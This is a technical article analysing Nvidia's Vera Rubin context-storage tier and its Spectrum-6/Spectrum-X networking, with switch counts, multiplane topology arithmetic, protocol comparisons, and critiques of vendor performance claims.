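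Lightbits Labs claims that its cache cuts the wait before a response from six minutes to less than a second, but the number of requests a server can handle may rise by much less. DDN is connecting its Infinia storage software to SCADA, an Nvidia framework that lets GPUs control storage access. *AI inference gets a new tier as context windows grow* (Gayton, 2026) describes a joint design by VAST Data, Supermicro and Solidigm in which VAST supplies the network storage and data services. A fair comparison of these products would use the same model, sessions, GPUs and number of drives for each. In August, Futurum was still waiting for results from customers or from MLPerf Storage, an industry benchmark, that would test Nvidia's claims.

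Nvidia's most impressive agent benchmark result does not fill this gap. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia reports that a Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 NVL72 on AgentX, a set of recorded coding sessions from SemiAnalysis. Nvidia ran the test itself with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it.

The comparison is between two generations of compute rack, and the GPUs, their links and the software all contribute to the result. Moving caches to host memory and storage is only one of several techniques Nvidia lists. Nvidia does not give results with CMX switched on and off, which would be needed to measure the storage tier's effect. DeepSeek V4's small cache also makes it a poor model for showing the benefit of extra storage. In an article about memory, Elmeleegy also cites a 30-fold gain on AgentX, but per dollar instead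 of per megawatt. Readers could easily mistake that figure for a measurement of the memory hierarchy.

### Other places to keep the context

Host memory is the simplest alternative to flash, and Vera Rubin customers get a lot of it with the compute rack. Shao and colleagues estimate that 128 agents with 128,000-token contexts need 381 GiB per GPU when Qwen3-Coder-30B is spread over eight GPUs. That is about half of what a Vera CPU can offer each Rubin GPU. Buying more is expensive. At the cloud prices Qiu and colleagues use, keeping a 43 GB Llama context for an hour costs 38 cents in host memory and about a third of a cent on an SSD.

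Local SSDs produced most of the gains in the tests above, without a storage rack. If an operator's router usually sends agents back to the server that holds their cache, CMX would be worth its cost only if it helped enough in the remaining cases, such as when servers are overloaded or fail, or when many servers share the same context.

Another option is to pool memory over Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard that lets processors use memory outside their own server. *Panmnesia boosts CXL scale with fabric switching* (Mellor, 2026) reports that Panmnesia, a Korean chip designer, has tested a CXL switch with up to 64 connected nodes. The tests measured the connection, not the performance of an AI model. Meta already uses CXL to reuse old memory chips in new servers. Pooled memory would avoid the delays of flash, but it still requires memory chips, which are scarce this year.

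The startup Majestic Labs wants to replace GPUs and their HBM. The company's planned server would have 8 to 128 TB of ordinary low-power memory, shared by up to 12 processors of its own design (Mellor, 2026, *Majestic Labs wants to solve memory-bound GPU problem*). The largest version could hold almost 3,000 full Llama contexts without moving any of them. But its 12 processors would share about 25.6 TB a second of memory bandwidth, little more than a single Rubin GPU has, so the server would suit paused agents better than active ones.

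Majestic claims that one of its racks has as much fast memory as 25 NVL72 racks. This is correct if you count only the NVL72's HBM, but the ratio falls to about seven if you also count its host memory.

An operator can also run fewer agents at once. In Shao and colleagues' test without any extra cache, reducing the number of active agents from 16 to 8 cut the total run time from 212 to 159 minutes. With fewer contexts sharing GPU memory, the server recomputed less than half as many tokens. Agents may wait longer to start, but this requires no new hardware, so it is worth trying before adding a storage tier.

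### Who has adopted it

At the March launch, Nvidia said that the AI lab Mistral AI and seven cloud providers (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda, Nebius, Oracle and Vultr) were "planning to adopt" STX for context storage. In the summary at the top of the same announcement, Nvidia calls them "early adopters", which makes the plans sound further along. Nvidia did not give order sizes or installation dates, and the list does not show that any of these companies runs STX today.

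In August, Futurum said it was still an open question whether AIC, Supermicro and QCT would deliver their systems to production customers in the second half of 2026, as promised. Later that month, a Solidigm director spoke of "this 3.5 tier that we're creating" in the interview Gayton reports.

Nvidia has since said the Vera Rubin platform is in full production, but that doesn't mean the partners' storage systems are shipping. Elmeleegy's November list of CMX partners is also weak evidence of shipping, because its links for Dell and IBM lead to pages from November 2025 and January 2026, before Nvidia announced STX. It is unclear whether any customer runs an STX system in production, with less than a month of the promised period left.

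Operators who need a shared cache sooner can use products that don't depend on STX. In *Demystifying the BlueField-4 & Inference Context Memory Storage Announcement*, Fox, writing for WEKA, says the company's Augmented Memory Grid already runs on standard GPU servers. Fox presents it as a first step toward Nvidia's design and says WEKA will recommend existing hardware wherever it is cheaper and faster than BlueField-4.

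## The SPX rack and the shape of the network

The switches in an SPX rack carry caches between STX racks and GPUs, and data between GPUs in different racks. A switch receives packets, small units of data, on one port and sends them out on another. The number of ports on each switch largely determines how many switches a data center needs and how many a packet passes through.

### The Spectrum-6 switches

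The Spectrum-6 chip forwards 102.4 terabits a second, twice as much as the previous generation. It has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits a second each. An operator can use each lane as a separate port or bundle lanes into fewer, faster ports, such as 128 ports of 800 gigabits. The total bandwidth is the same either way, but 512 ports can connect the chip to four times as many devices as 128 ports.

Nvidia's hardware manual lists four models in the SN6000 series:

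| Model | Chips | Ports | Height | Cooling | Optics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN6600 | 1 | 128 × 800 gigabits/s | 3 rack units | Air | Plug-in |
| SN6600-LD | 1 | 128 × 800 gigabits/s | 2 rack units | Liquid | Plug-in |
| SN6810-LD | 1 | 128 × 800 gigabits/s | 2 rack units | Liquid | Built in |
| SN6800-LD | 4 | 2,048 × 200 gigabits/s | 5 rack units | Liquid | Built in |

The three single-chip models can also run as 512 ports of 200 gigabits. Each chip has 160 MB of memory for packets waiting to leave. That holds 12.5 microseconds of traffic at full load, so a switch can absorb only very short bursts.

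The liquid-cooled models have no fans or power supplies and rely on the rack instead, which makes them the natural choice for an SPX. The air-cooled SN6600 has five fans and four power supplies and suits an ordinary rack. An SPX uses the same frame, power system and cooling water (at up to 45°C) as the NVL72, so a hall prepared for the compute racks can also house the network racks.

Nvidia's product page lists the SN6800 with 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second, while the manual lists 2,048 ports of 200 and no 800-gigabit mode. The total bandwidth is the same. According to the manual, fibers inside the box "shuffle" the connections among the four chips. Presumably the four lanes of each connector go to four different chips, so no chip could combine them into a single 800-gigabit port.

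### Which traffic passes through the rack

A POD has several networks, and only some of them use SPX racks:

| Network | What it connects | Through an SPX rack? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | The 72 GPUs in one NVL72, over NVLink | No |
| Scale-out | GPUs in different racks | Yes |
| Storage | Compute trays and STX racks | Yes, in Nvidia's description of the POD |
| Users and control | Servers, users and outside services | Possibly |
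| Maintenance | The management ports of every machine | No need, because the traffic is light |

NVLink is by far the fastest of these, giving each Rubin GPU 3.6 TB a second, counting both directions. For traffic to other racks, an NVL72 has 144 ConnectX-9 network adapters, two per GPU, and each pair provides 1.6 terabits a second each way, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). That is 0.4 TB a second counting both directions, a ninth of the NVLink figure.

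Storage traffic leaves through the BlueField-4 in each tray instead, and its route depends on the buyer's design. In Nvidia's *Network Fabrics*, a guide to clusters of smaller Rubin servers with eight GPUs each, storage has its own Ethernet network. It uses Spectrum-4 switches, two generations older than Spectrum-6, and supplies each group of 576 GPUs with 400 GB a second of storage bandwidth, an amount one STX server can send by itself.

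At the break-even rate of 10.5 GB a second in the Llama example, only 38 of the 576 GPUs could reload their caches at once. A network of that size may be adequate for training data and saved models. An operator who wants GPUs to fetch context from flash continuously needs much more bandwidth, which is a good reason to run storage traffic through Spectrum-6 switches.

### The copper spine in the CPU and storage racks

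The CPU and STX racks use a design called MGX ETL, with Spectrum-6 switch trays in the middle and a spine of ready-made copper cable cartridges at the back. The servers plug into the spine, so their traffic reaches the switches without optical parts. Each switch tray also has 32 sockets at the front for optical modules, which connect the rack to the rest of the POD, according to Nvidia's post on the system.

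If each front socket carries 1.6 terabits a second, as on the SN6600, the 32 sockets use half of the chip's lanes and leave 256 for the copper spine. Nvidia says an ETL rack can hold up to 256 GPUs or other processors, so each could have one lane to every tray. With eight trays, each processor would get 1.6 terabits a second and could reach any of the others through a single switch.

An STX rack needs less. Sixteen servers of QCT's May design, with four 800-gigabit ports each, use 256 lanes. The 64 BlueField-4s that StorageReview counts in a CPU rack use the same number. A single tray could therefore carry all 6.4 TB a second that the flash servers can send and pass it on through its front sockets. But if that tray failed, every cache in the rack would be unreachable. Spreading the lanes over several trays avoids this.

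Because the trays already act as a first layer of switches, traffic between two ETL racks needs only one more layer, which an SPX can provide. The NVL72 compute rack has no Ethernet switches, so its adapters connect by cable to the SPX racks, which must provide both layers. The Groq LPX rack is also an ETL design, but its copper spine links the LPUs directly to each other without Ethernet switches.

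### How far two tiers reach

Large networks arrange their switches in tiers. In a two-tier network, the GPUs connect to leaf switches, and the leaves connect to spine switches. (These spines are switches, unlike the copper spine in a rack.) To let every GPU send at full speed to any other, a leaf needs as much bandwidth going up as coming down. With *k* ports per switch, this works out as follows:

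- each leaf connects to k/2 GPUs and k/2 spines
- each spine has k ports, so there can be at most k leaves
- the network serves k × k/2 = k²/2 GPUs

A Spectrum-6 switch with 64 ports of 1.6 terabits can give each GPU its full bandwidth through one port. Two tiers of these switches reach 64²/2 = 2,048 GPUs. The alternative is to split each GPU's 1.6 terabits into eight lanes, each going to a different switch. This creates eight parallel networks, called planes, and every GPU has one 200-gigabit port in each. Each switch now has 512 ports, so two tiers in each plane reach 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs.

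| Ports per switch | Planes | Limit with two tiers | Limit with three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1.6 terabits/s | 1 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 × 800 gigabits/s | 2 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 256 × 400 gigabits/s | 4 | 32,768 | 4.2 million |
| 512 × 200 gigabits/s | 8 | 131,072 | 34 million |

(The three-tier limit is k³/4. For the largest case, Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, give 16 million, about half of what the formula allows.)

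The last row matches the "128K GPUs in two tiers" on Nvidia's product page, where Nvidia describes this as "64x more than single-plane networks". The factor of 64 is 131,072 divided by 2,048. It arises because splitting each port eight ways multiplies the number of GPUs that two tiers can connect by eight squared.

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) shows that Nvidia's conference slides confirm the 64 ports of 1.6 terabits but compare 8,000 GPUs with 512,000. Both totals are four times the earlier figures because Nvidia also divides the GPUs into four rails, groups that each have their own network. Two tiers of switches can't connect four rails of that size, so to reach a GPU on another rail, a GPU first sends its data over NVLink to a neighbor on that rail.

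The 64-fold gain is real, but the baseline is a network that few builders of large clusters would choose. An operator with 50,000 GPUs and 64-port switches would add a third tier, which raises the limit to 65,536. A multiplane network would let that operator connect the same GPUs with one fewer tier.

The 128K figure doesn't depend on Spectrum-6 either. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that OpenAI and Microsoft built with the previous generation of Nvidia and Broadcom switches. The chips in those switches handle 51.2 terabits a second, enough for 512 ports of 100 gigabits a second, so eight planes reach the same 131,072 GPUs. Spectrum-6 doubles the bandwidth each GPU gets in a network of that size.

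### Where the 1.7-fold saving comes from

Nvidia says multiplane networks cut the number of switches by a factor of 1.7. According to ServeTheHome, the comparison is with a traditional multi-tier, single-rail network. The figure follows from the arithmetic above.

A full two-tier network of k-port switches has k leaves and k/2 spines, or 3k/2 switches, for k²/2 GPUs, which is 3/k switches per GPU. A full three-tier network needs 5/k. With 64-port switches, a three-tier network therefore needs 5/64 of a switch per GPU. Eight two-tier planes of 512-port switches need 8 × 3/512, or 3/64, so the three-tier network needs about 1.67 times as many switches.

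Connecting 65,536 GPUs this way takes 3,072 switches instead of 5,120, or three-fifths as many. Araujo and colleagues find the same ratio for their own design. They also find that it needs two-thirds as many optical parts, because data crosses two layers of links instead of three.

Multiple planes save switches only when a single-plane network would need a third tier. Up to 2,048 GPUs, a single-plane network also needs only two tiers and uses the same 3/64 of a switch per GPU. A single POD is well below that limit, so a customer who buys just one saves no switches by using multiple planes.

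Packets also pass through fewer switches, at most three in a two-tier network compared with five in a three-tier one. Araujo and colleagues measured 5.09 microseconds between two servers on the same leaf and 6.54 on different leaves, so two extra switches added about 1.5 microseconds. A third tier would probably add about as much again. The delay hardly matters when a GPU loads a large cache, but it matters more when GPUs train a model together, because they exchange many short messages and all wait for the slowest one.

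### When a plane fails

For a small cluster, the main benefit of several planes is that a GPU can lose a link and keep working. Khashab and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, cut one link to a server while it was sending data. The connection crashed with a single plane, but with four planes, traffic stopped and then resumed in less than 3 milliseconds over the other three, at 75% of full speed. With eight planes, the server would keep 87.5% of full speed.

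If a BlueField-4 split its 800 gigabits per second across four planes in the same way, losing one plane would increase the time to reload a 43 GB cache from 0.43 to 0.57 seconds, which is still much faster than recomputing the cache.

Araujo and colleagues report that during a production training job on 50,000 GPUs, an optical module on a leaf switch failed briefly and interrupted its links to four servers, three of which were part of the job. Throughput fell by about a quarter for a minute, then recovered without a restart of the job. In another job, on 75,000 GPUs, four spine switches needed a reboot. In the case they show in detail, throughput dipped when the switch stopped forwarding packets, but the reboot itself had no effect. The researchers now leave unreliable links between leaves and spines in service during repairs because the adapters avoid those links.

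The planes are less independent near the GPU. In OpenAI's network, one optical module carries all four of an adapter's links, so if it fails, all four go down and the connections break. Araujo and colleagues call this rare. A Rubin GPU has two adapters, so half of its lanes would survive, but the connections on the affected adapter would presumably still break. If the SN6800 spreads each connector over its four chips, it has a similar weakness, because a fault that stops the whole switch would affect four planes at once.

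### What the planes cost

Splitting each link across eight planes means the GPUs in a POD need 9,216 links to the leaf switches instead of 1,152, and another 9,216 between the leaves and spines. Each link has an eighth of the capacity, so the total is the same, but installers have far more connections to match up, clean and test. Khashab and colleagues note that dust from a construction site is enough to make an optical connection unreliable.

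Shuffle boxes reduce the work by letting installers lay fewer, thicker cables. As Nvidia explained in August, these passive boxes, which need no power, sort the fibers from each adapter and send them to the different planes. But a fiber in the wrong position connects a GPU to the wrong plane, so the operator has to check the wiring before starting a large job.

An adapter with four lanes also has to choose a lane for every packet, and the packets of a single transfer can arrive out of order. Older RDMA hardware is designed for packets that arrive roughly in order. In both Nvidia's design and the one OpenAI uses, the receiving adapter writes each packet straight to its final place in memory, so the order of arrival doesn't affect the data. Nvidia's adapter then puts the completion notices in order, so applications run as if the packets had arrived in order.

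Khashab and colleagues found that more than 97% of production traffic tolerates out-of-order packets. The rest is mostly control messages, which can stay on one path.

The adapter also has to detect when one plane is slower than the others and send it less data. With equal shares, the whole transfer would slow to the pace of the slowest plane. A multiplane network therefore depends on the adapters as much as on the switches, so a buyer can't get its full benefit by replacing only the switches.

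### How many switches a POD needs

Nvidia's post on the POD does not give a switch count, but a rough estimate is possible under three assumptions: each of the 1,152 GPUs gets its full 1.6 terabits a second, the leaf switches have equal bandwidth up and down, and every switch has one Spectrum-6 chip.

The GPUs then have 1,152 × 8 = 9,216 lanes. Each leaf switch connects to 256 of them, so the network needs 36 leaves. The leaves have another 9,216 lanes going up to the spines. Each spine switch connects to 512 of those, so the network needs 18 spines, for a total of 54 switches.

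Keeping eight planes completely separate takes a few more switches, because each plane needs a whole number of them. Each plane has 1,152 lanes, which require 4.5 leaves and 2.25 spines, rounded up to five leaves and three spines. Eight planes therefore need 64 switches, or 16 of the four-chip SN6800s.

The compute racks also need switches for storage and user traffic. Their 288 BlueField-4s have 1,152 lanes of 200 gigabits each, which require another five leaf switches and three spine switches. The STX and CPU racks have their own leaf switches but need some spine ports. A POD with full bandwidth everywhere would therefore have roughly 60 to 75 switches in its SPX racks.

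An operator could use fewer switches. With four rails and eight planes, each combination of rail and plane has only 288 GPUs, which fit on a single 512-port switch. That design needs 32 switches and no spines for the GPU traffic, if NVLink carries all traffic between rails. Each switch would have 224 ports left to connect to other PODs, too few to carry the traffic of all 288 GPUs at full speed.

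Published figures for InfiniBand provide a check on the estimate of 54 Spectrum-6 switches. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives 16 leaf and 8 spine switches for 1,152 Rubin GPUs, with 1,152 cables in each layer. That is one 800-gigabit link per GPU, half the bandwidth assumed here. Doubling the bandwidth would take 48 switches instead of 24. The Spectrum-6 estimate is an eighth higher because each InfiniBand switch has an eighth more capacity, with 144 ports of 800 gigabits, or 115.2 terabits a second.

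In Supermicro's version of the system, a unit of 1,152 GPUs has 16 compute racks, six networking racks, four racks of high-performance storage and two for context memory, DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reports. Supermicro says that Nvidia's reference architecture defines what such a unit should contain. Spread across the six networking racks, 60 to 75 switches would come to about 10 to 13 per rack, which fits easily if each switch is two rack units high. Filling every compute tray's storage link would take four and a half context-memory racks with 16 flash servers each, more than the two in Supermicro's unit.

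### When to choose InfiniBand

Ordering an SPX rack with Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches instead of Spectrum-6 affects only the traffic between GPUs. The CPU and STX racks have Ethernet built into their copper spines, and Nvidia's InfiniBand design for Rubin servers still uses separate Ethernet networks for storage, users and maintenance. A buyer who chooses InfiniBand therefore has to run both InfiniBand and Ethernet.

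That can be worthwhile for a cluster that mostly trains large models or runs scientific simulations, especially if the operator already has InfiniBand equipment and staff who know it. InfiniBand switches can also add up results from many GPUs as the data passes through, which reduces the data each GPU receives. Cluster size matters too, because with 144 ports per switch and one link per GPU, two tiers connect at most 144²/2 = 10,368 GPUs, enough for nine PODs. A larger cluster would need a third tier or several planes.

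Ethernet makes more sense for a cloud company that rents its GPUs to many customers, expects to grow past 10,000 GPUs, or wants the option of buying switches from someone else. It also suits a buyer mainly interested in agents and their stored context, since that traffic uses Ethernet anyway.

InfiniBand's technical lead has also narrowed. According to Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, Spectrum-X adopted several of InfiniBand's best features, including load balancing and congestion control. OpenAI, whose training jobs are among the largest in the world, runs its multiplane networks on Ethernet, partly with Nvidia's Spectrum-X equipment.

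## How Spectrum-X keeps traffic moving

Ordinary Ethernet may send several large transfers down one link while the link beside it is idle, so a network with enough switches and links can still run far below full speed. Spectrum-X avoids this by choosing a path for each packet rather than for each transfer. Much of the remaining design deals with problems that per-packet routing can't fix or makes harder, such as overloaded receivers, lost packets and failed links.

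### Why ordinary Ethernet struggles

Most AI clusters that use Ethernet run RDMA over it with a standard called RoCE. An ordinary RoCE adapter expects packets to arrive in order, so the switches keep each flow (a stream of packets between two adapters) on a single path. A switch picks the path by hashing the packet's addresses, which is close to picking at random. This works for web traffic, where thousands of small flows spread roughly evenly across the paths, but GPUs produce a few very large flows that all start at the same moment.

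Suppose four GPUs on one leaf switch each send 1 GB to other parts of the cluster, and the switch has four uplinks of 800 gigabits a second. If each flow gets its own link, every transfer takes 10 milliseconds. The chance of that is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%, when each flow is assigned a link at random. If two flows share a link, each gets half the bandwidth and takes 20 milliseconds, while another link carries nothing. In training, all four GPUs then wait 20 milliseconds for the slowest transfer.

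Larger switches don't solve the problem. With 32 flows and 32 uplinks, an average of (1 − 1/32)³², or 36%, of the links get no flow, so the switch starts the exchange with only 64% of its uplink bandwidth in use. The busiest link usually carries at least three flows, which makes the exchange take at least three times as long as it should.

Tests show losses of about this size. On 64 GPUs passing data around a ring, Araujo and colleagues found that RoCE with one connection per transfer generally reached half the possible throughput. The usual remedy, splitting each transfer over several connections, helped, but using more than eight brought little further improvement.

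### A path for every packet

In Spectrum-X, the adapter and the switches each choose part of a packet's path. For each packet, the adapter rules out planes that have failed or are too congested on the way to the destination, then uses the remaining plane with the shortest queue at the adapter's ports. Within that plane, each switch compares the queues on all its ports that lead to the destination and forwards the packet through a port with one of the shortest queues. In the example with four GPUs, every link would carry about a quarter of each transfer, and all four transfers would finish in about 10 milliseconds.

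This has to happen in hardware because a 10 MB transfer at 800 gigabits a second lasts a tenth of a millisecond, and software that needs a few milliseconds to react is too late. Khashab and colleagues simulated a switch with 256 output ports to find out how fresh the queue information must be. Queues stayed short when the information was 100 nanoseconds old, but grew almost fivefold when it was one microsecond old. At 2.5 microseconds, the choices were no better than random, which added about 20 microseconds to the slowest packets.

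Packets then arrive out of order, which the receiving adapter hides from applications.

### When many senders overload one receiver

If seven GPUs send to the same GPU at full speed, only one-seventh of the data can get through, whatever paths the packets take. Engineers call this incast, and only slowing the senders fixes it. Spectrum-X adapters send probe packets and measure how long the replies take. If the replies start taking longer, a queue is growing somewhere, so the adapter reduces its rate. Switches also mark packets to signal congestion inside the network, but only once spreading the load no longer helps. Otherwise, a brief queue that the switch could clear by itself would slow the sender unnecessarily.

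The adapter keeps a separate rate for each plane. Khashab and colleagues tested this by removing three-quarters of the uplinks from two leaf switches on a four-plane network while other traffic was running. With one shared rate for all planes, throughput in one pattern fell from 94.5 to 47.3 GB a second. With separate rates, it stayed at 93.7. However, transfers below about 4 MB ended before the adapters detected the imbalance and lost up to a quarter of their speed.

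Switch queues can also fill before the senders slow down. Spectrum-X then relies on priority flow control (PFC), in which a switch signals the device feeding it to pause. This makes the network "lossless", meaning that switches don't discard packets because of congestion. A lossless network suits per-packet routing because a gap in the sequence almost always means that a packet is late rather than lost.

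A pause can also stop packets bound for uncongested destinations. If the pauses spread backward from switch to switch, they can stall much of the network. Araujo and colleagues had seven servers overload one receiver while an unrelated transfer went to an idle server in the same rack. With ordinary RoCE and its standard congestion control, the unrelated transfer lost about 25% of its speed. When each transfer used eight connections, the average loss was smaller, but in some one-second intervals the speed fell by 75%.

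The unrelated transfer was unaffected under Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a newer protocol that runs without pauses. The test used Broadcom equipment, so it shows the danger of PFC in general rather than a fault in Spectrum-X. Khashab and colleagues say they have seen no runaway pauses in more than two years of running Spectrum-X on very large clusters, but they still install a watchdog that detects and stops such pauses.

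### Lost packets and failed links

Packets still go missing when links fail or corrupt data. Ordinary RoCE then resends the missing packet and everything sent after it. At 800 gigabits a second and a round trip of 13 microseconds, about 1.3 MB is in transit at any time, or about 320 packets of 4 KB, and losing one can mean resending all of them.

The receiver regularly reports which packets have arrived, so MRC resends only the missing ones. If congestion would force a switch to discard a packet, the switch can instead cut off the data and forward only the header, which prompts the receiver to request the packet again immediately. When Araujo and colleagues dropped 0.1% of packets at random, MRC ran large ring exchanges at nearly full speed. At 1%, MRC reached about a third of the intended throughput, and RoCE was practically unusable. RoCE did better when every GPU exchanged large messages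 with every other GPU. A loss of 0.1% then made little difference because other connections kept the links busy.

When a link fails, lost packets must be resent on a new path. A Spectrum switch stops using one of its own links within about 100 nanoseconds of the link failing. If the link to a distant server fails, the adapter gets no reply to its probes on that plane and moves the traffic to other planes. This recovery takes 3 milliseconds, as described in the last section. Nvidia's software alternative took 1.08 seconds in the same study, about 360 times as long. In August 2026 Nvidia advertised hardware recovery as 11 times faster than software but didn't describe the test, so the two comparisons probably used different software.

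Recovery time matters more as clusters grow. Khashab and colleagues simulated 256,000 GPUs on four planes with a very high failure rate. The slowest 1% of exchanges took 20% longer than normal if adapters recovered within 10 milliseconds, 53% longer at 100 milliseconds and 260% longer at 300.

MRC leaves rerouting to the adapters, while the switches follow fixed routes. After a loss, the sender stops using that path and occasionally probes it to check whether it works again. Rerouting around a failure between switches takes microseconds, compared with seconds or tens of seconds on a conventional network, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). If a link at the adapter itself fails, connections using MRC on Nvidia's ConnectX-8 adapter typically need a few seconds to settle on the remaining planes, whereas Nvidia measured 3 milliseconds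 with its own transport on the same model.

### The choice of transport

Nvidia's "choice of RDMA transport models" does include MRC. In its post on the protocol, Nvidia lists its own Adaptive RDMA, MRC and "other custom protocols" as options on Spectrum-X. These and the main alternatives differ mostly in where the path choice happens and whether switches may discard packets:

| Protocol | Specified by | Path choice | When a switch queue fills |
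|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RoCE | InfiniBand Trade Association | Switch, once per flow | Usually pauses traffic |
| Spectrum-X Adaptive RDMA | Nvidia | Adapter and switch, per packet | Pauses traffic |
| MRC | AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Adapter, per packet | Discards or trims packets |
| Ultra Ethernet | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | Adapter, per packet | Discards or trims packets |
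| MetaRoCE | Meta | Adapter, per packet | Discards packets |

The six companies published MRC through the Open Compute Project, which shares data-center designs. MRC keeps RoCE's programming model and adds packet spraying, trimming and congestion control from Ultra Ethernet, an industry effort to replace RoCE with an entirely new protocol. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new design needs new hardware and software, plus years of work to make different vendors' products compatible. MRC is still a separate protocol from RoCE, and an MRC connection can't communicate with a standard RoCE one.

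Ultra Ethernet has continued to develop in the meantime. The consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025. Version 1.1, which Kerner (2026), in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*, reported in October, adds links within a GPU group and programmable congestion control. Meta released its own protocol in August. Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRoCE*, also reject pauses and put the decisions in the adapter, on the grounds that "the fabric sees packets, but the NIC sees intent". (A NIC is a network adapter.)

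Nvidia's engineers have worked on both sides of this disagreement. Several co-authored MRC, while Khashab and colleagues argue that the sender shouldn't use a single value to choose both the plane and the path within it, as MRC does. In their test, a method that uses a single value fluctuated between 55 and 80 GB a second on large exchanges, while Spectrum-X reached about 92. But they don't identify the method as MRC, and their version of it probably doesn't perform as well as the best one would.

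### Training and agents on the same network

Training traffic is regular because thousands of GPUs repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step. Agent inference produces at least two other kinds of traffic, with different requirements.

When an agent resumes, a cache read moves its KV cache from an STX rack to one compute tray in a burst that can last from a millisecond to almost half a second, depending on the model and context length. A slow read holds up only that agent and perhaps a few requests behind it.

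The other is expert routing. Many large models consist partly of experts, sub-networks on different GPUs, and each token passes through only a few of them in each layer. Within an NVL72 this traffic uses NVLink, but if the experts are spread over several racks, it crosses the Ethernet network as many small messages. If a model has 60 such layers and each token's data goes out to the experts and back in every one, that makes 120 trips per token, and an extra 10 microseconds per trip adds 1.2 milliseconds. At 160 tokens a second, that is about a fifth of the time available for each token.

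Cache reads can disturb training exchanges and expert routing that use the same switches. One STX server can send 400 GB a second, but the BlueField-4 in a compute tray can receive only 100 GB a second. If a server sent at full speed to one tray, the excess would fill a Spectrum-6 chip's 160 MB of packet memory in about half a millisecond. Congestion control should slow the server before then. If it reacts too late, a lossless network pauses the links leading to that switch, and GPU exchanges on those links may stop too, much like the unrelated transfer in the Broadcom test.

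GPU exchanges can also slow cache reads, but the harm is smaller. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters when a read takes 430 milliseconds, though it would matter for a very compact cache that normally arrives in one millisecond.

An operator can limit the interference by putting storage on separate switches or in a separate traffic class, since PFC pauses one class at a time. Separation is especially useful with MRC. Araujo and colleagues warn that if single-path traffic shares the network, MRC runs only as fast as its most congested plane allows. MRC supports only RDMA writes, but storage software commonly uses reads too, so cache traffic would probably need a different transport.

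Nvidia's tests of shared networks are encouraging, but they don't cover many storage servers sending to one receiver. Khashab and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers while 16 others generated heavy traffic between pairs of GPUs. Each training step took 668 milliseconds on Spectrum-X, compared with 667 without the other traffic. On ordinary Ethernet, the added traffic increased the time from 735 to 1,180 milliseconds.

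Nvidia compared Spectrum-X with standard RoCE by measuring storage reads and writes by H100 servers on its Israel-1 supercomputer, according to Blocks and Files' *Nvidia says Spectrum-X adaptive routing can boost storage fabric bandwidth*. A 2025 Nvidia post that Khashab and colleagues cite puts the gain for storage at up to 48%.

### The 1.6-fold and 95% claims

At the Spectrum-6 launch in July 2026, Nvidia claimed up to 1.6 times the AI networking performance of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" and up to 95% efficiency on more than 100,000 GPUs. It gave no test configuration for either figure.

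Both figures are older than Spectrum-6. In October 2024 Nvidia (2024) announced that xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 Hopper GPUs, had maintained 95% data throughput while training a model. Colossus used Spectrum-4 switches and BlueField-3 adapters, two generations behind the Vera Rubin equipment. Nvidia said standard Ethernet would deliver only 60%, but did not say that anyone had run Colossus on it. A slide deck from Nvidia (2025) describes an increase "from typical 60% to 95% effective bandwidth" as a 1.6-fold gain. Both figures therefore express the same claim, since 95 divided by 60 is 1.58.

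The 60% baseline is plausible for untuned Ethernet. It is close to the 64% in the example with 32 flows, and above the half that Araujo and colleagues measured. Still, the gain depends heavily on the test. Khashab and colleagues compared Spectrum-X with RoCE that used one path per flow and standard congestion control, on Hopper and Blackwell clusters:

| Test | Ordinary Ethernet | Spectrum-X | Gain |
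|---|---|---|---|
| Training step, quiet network | 735 ms | 667 ms | 1.10 times |
| All GPUs exchanging data, quiet network | 43 GB/s | 49.3 GB/s | 1.15 times |
| Pairs of GPUs, full load | 300 gigabits/s (median) | 377 gigabits/s (slowest 1%) | 1.26 times |
| Training step, busy network | 1,180 ms | 668 ms | 1.77 times |

The gain is largest when several jobs share the network, so a cloud provider has more reason to expect the 1.6 figure than a company running one job at a time. The size of the gain also depends on which statistic is used. In the test with pairs of GPUs, some pairs on ordinary Ethernet dropped to 25 gigabits a second, a fifteenth of the Spectrum-X figure. Nvidia had earlier reported more than four times the effective bandwidth of traditional Ethernet in the same type of test on Israel-1.

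Operators have published fewer numbers. OpenAI and Microsoft's data, in the paper by Araujo and colleagues, come closest to a check on the 95% figure. On a cluster with MRC and Nvidia's previous generation of switches, one server sent data to another at 770 gigabits a second, or 96% of the maximum. With 42,000 GPUs each exchanging data with a neighbor, the rate reached 92 gigabytes a second per adapter, or 92% of the maximum. These results make 95% believable at large scale, although Nvidia employees co-wrote the paper and the exchange pattern was easy.

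Similar gains are possible without Nvidia's network equipment. In the 64-GPU ring test, MRC ran on AMD adapters and Broadcom switches, and a single MRC connection outperformed 16 RoCE connections. A buyer should therefore compare Spectrum-X with other networks that choose a path for every packet, which the 1.6-fold figure does not do.

A faster network also raises a cluster's output by less than the increase in network speed. If GPUs spend 20% of their time waiting for the network, making the network 1.6 times as fast increases output by 8%. In its August post, Nvidia nevertheless linked its multiplane design to "1.6x higher AI factory output". A gain that large would require GPUs that spend almost all their time waiting, or a baseline with frequent failures.

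### Where Spectrum-6 is in use

By May 2026 Spectrum-X was running in tens of customer clusters with more than a million GPUs in total, according to Khashab and colleagues. Those clusters used earlier switches, as do the OpenAI and Microsoft sites that run MRC.

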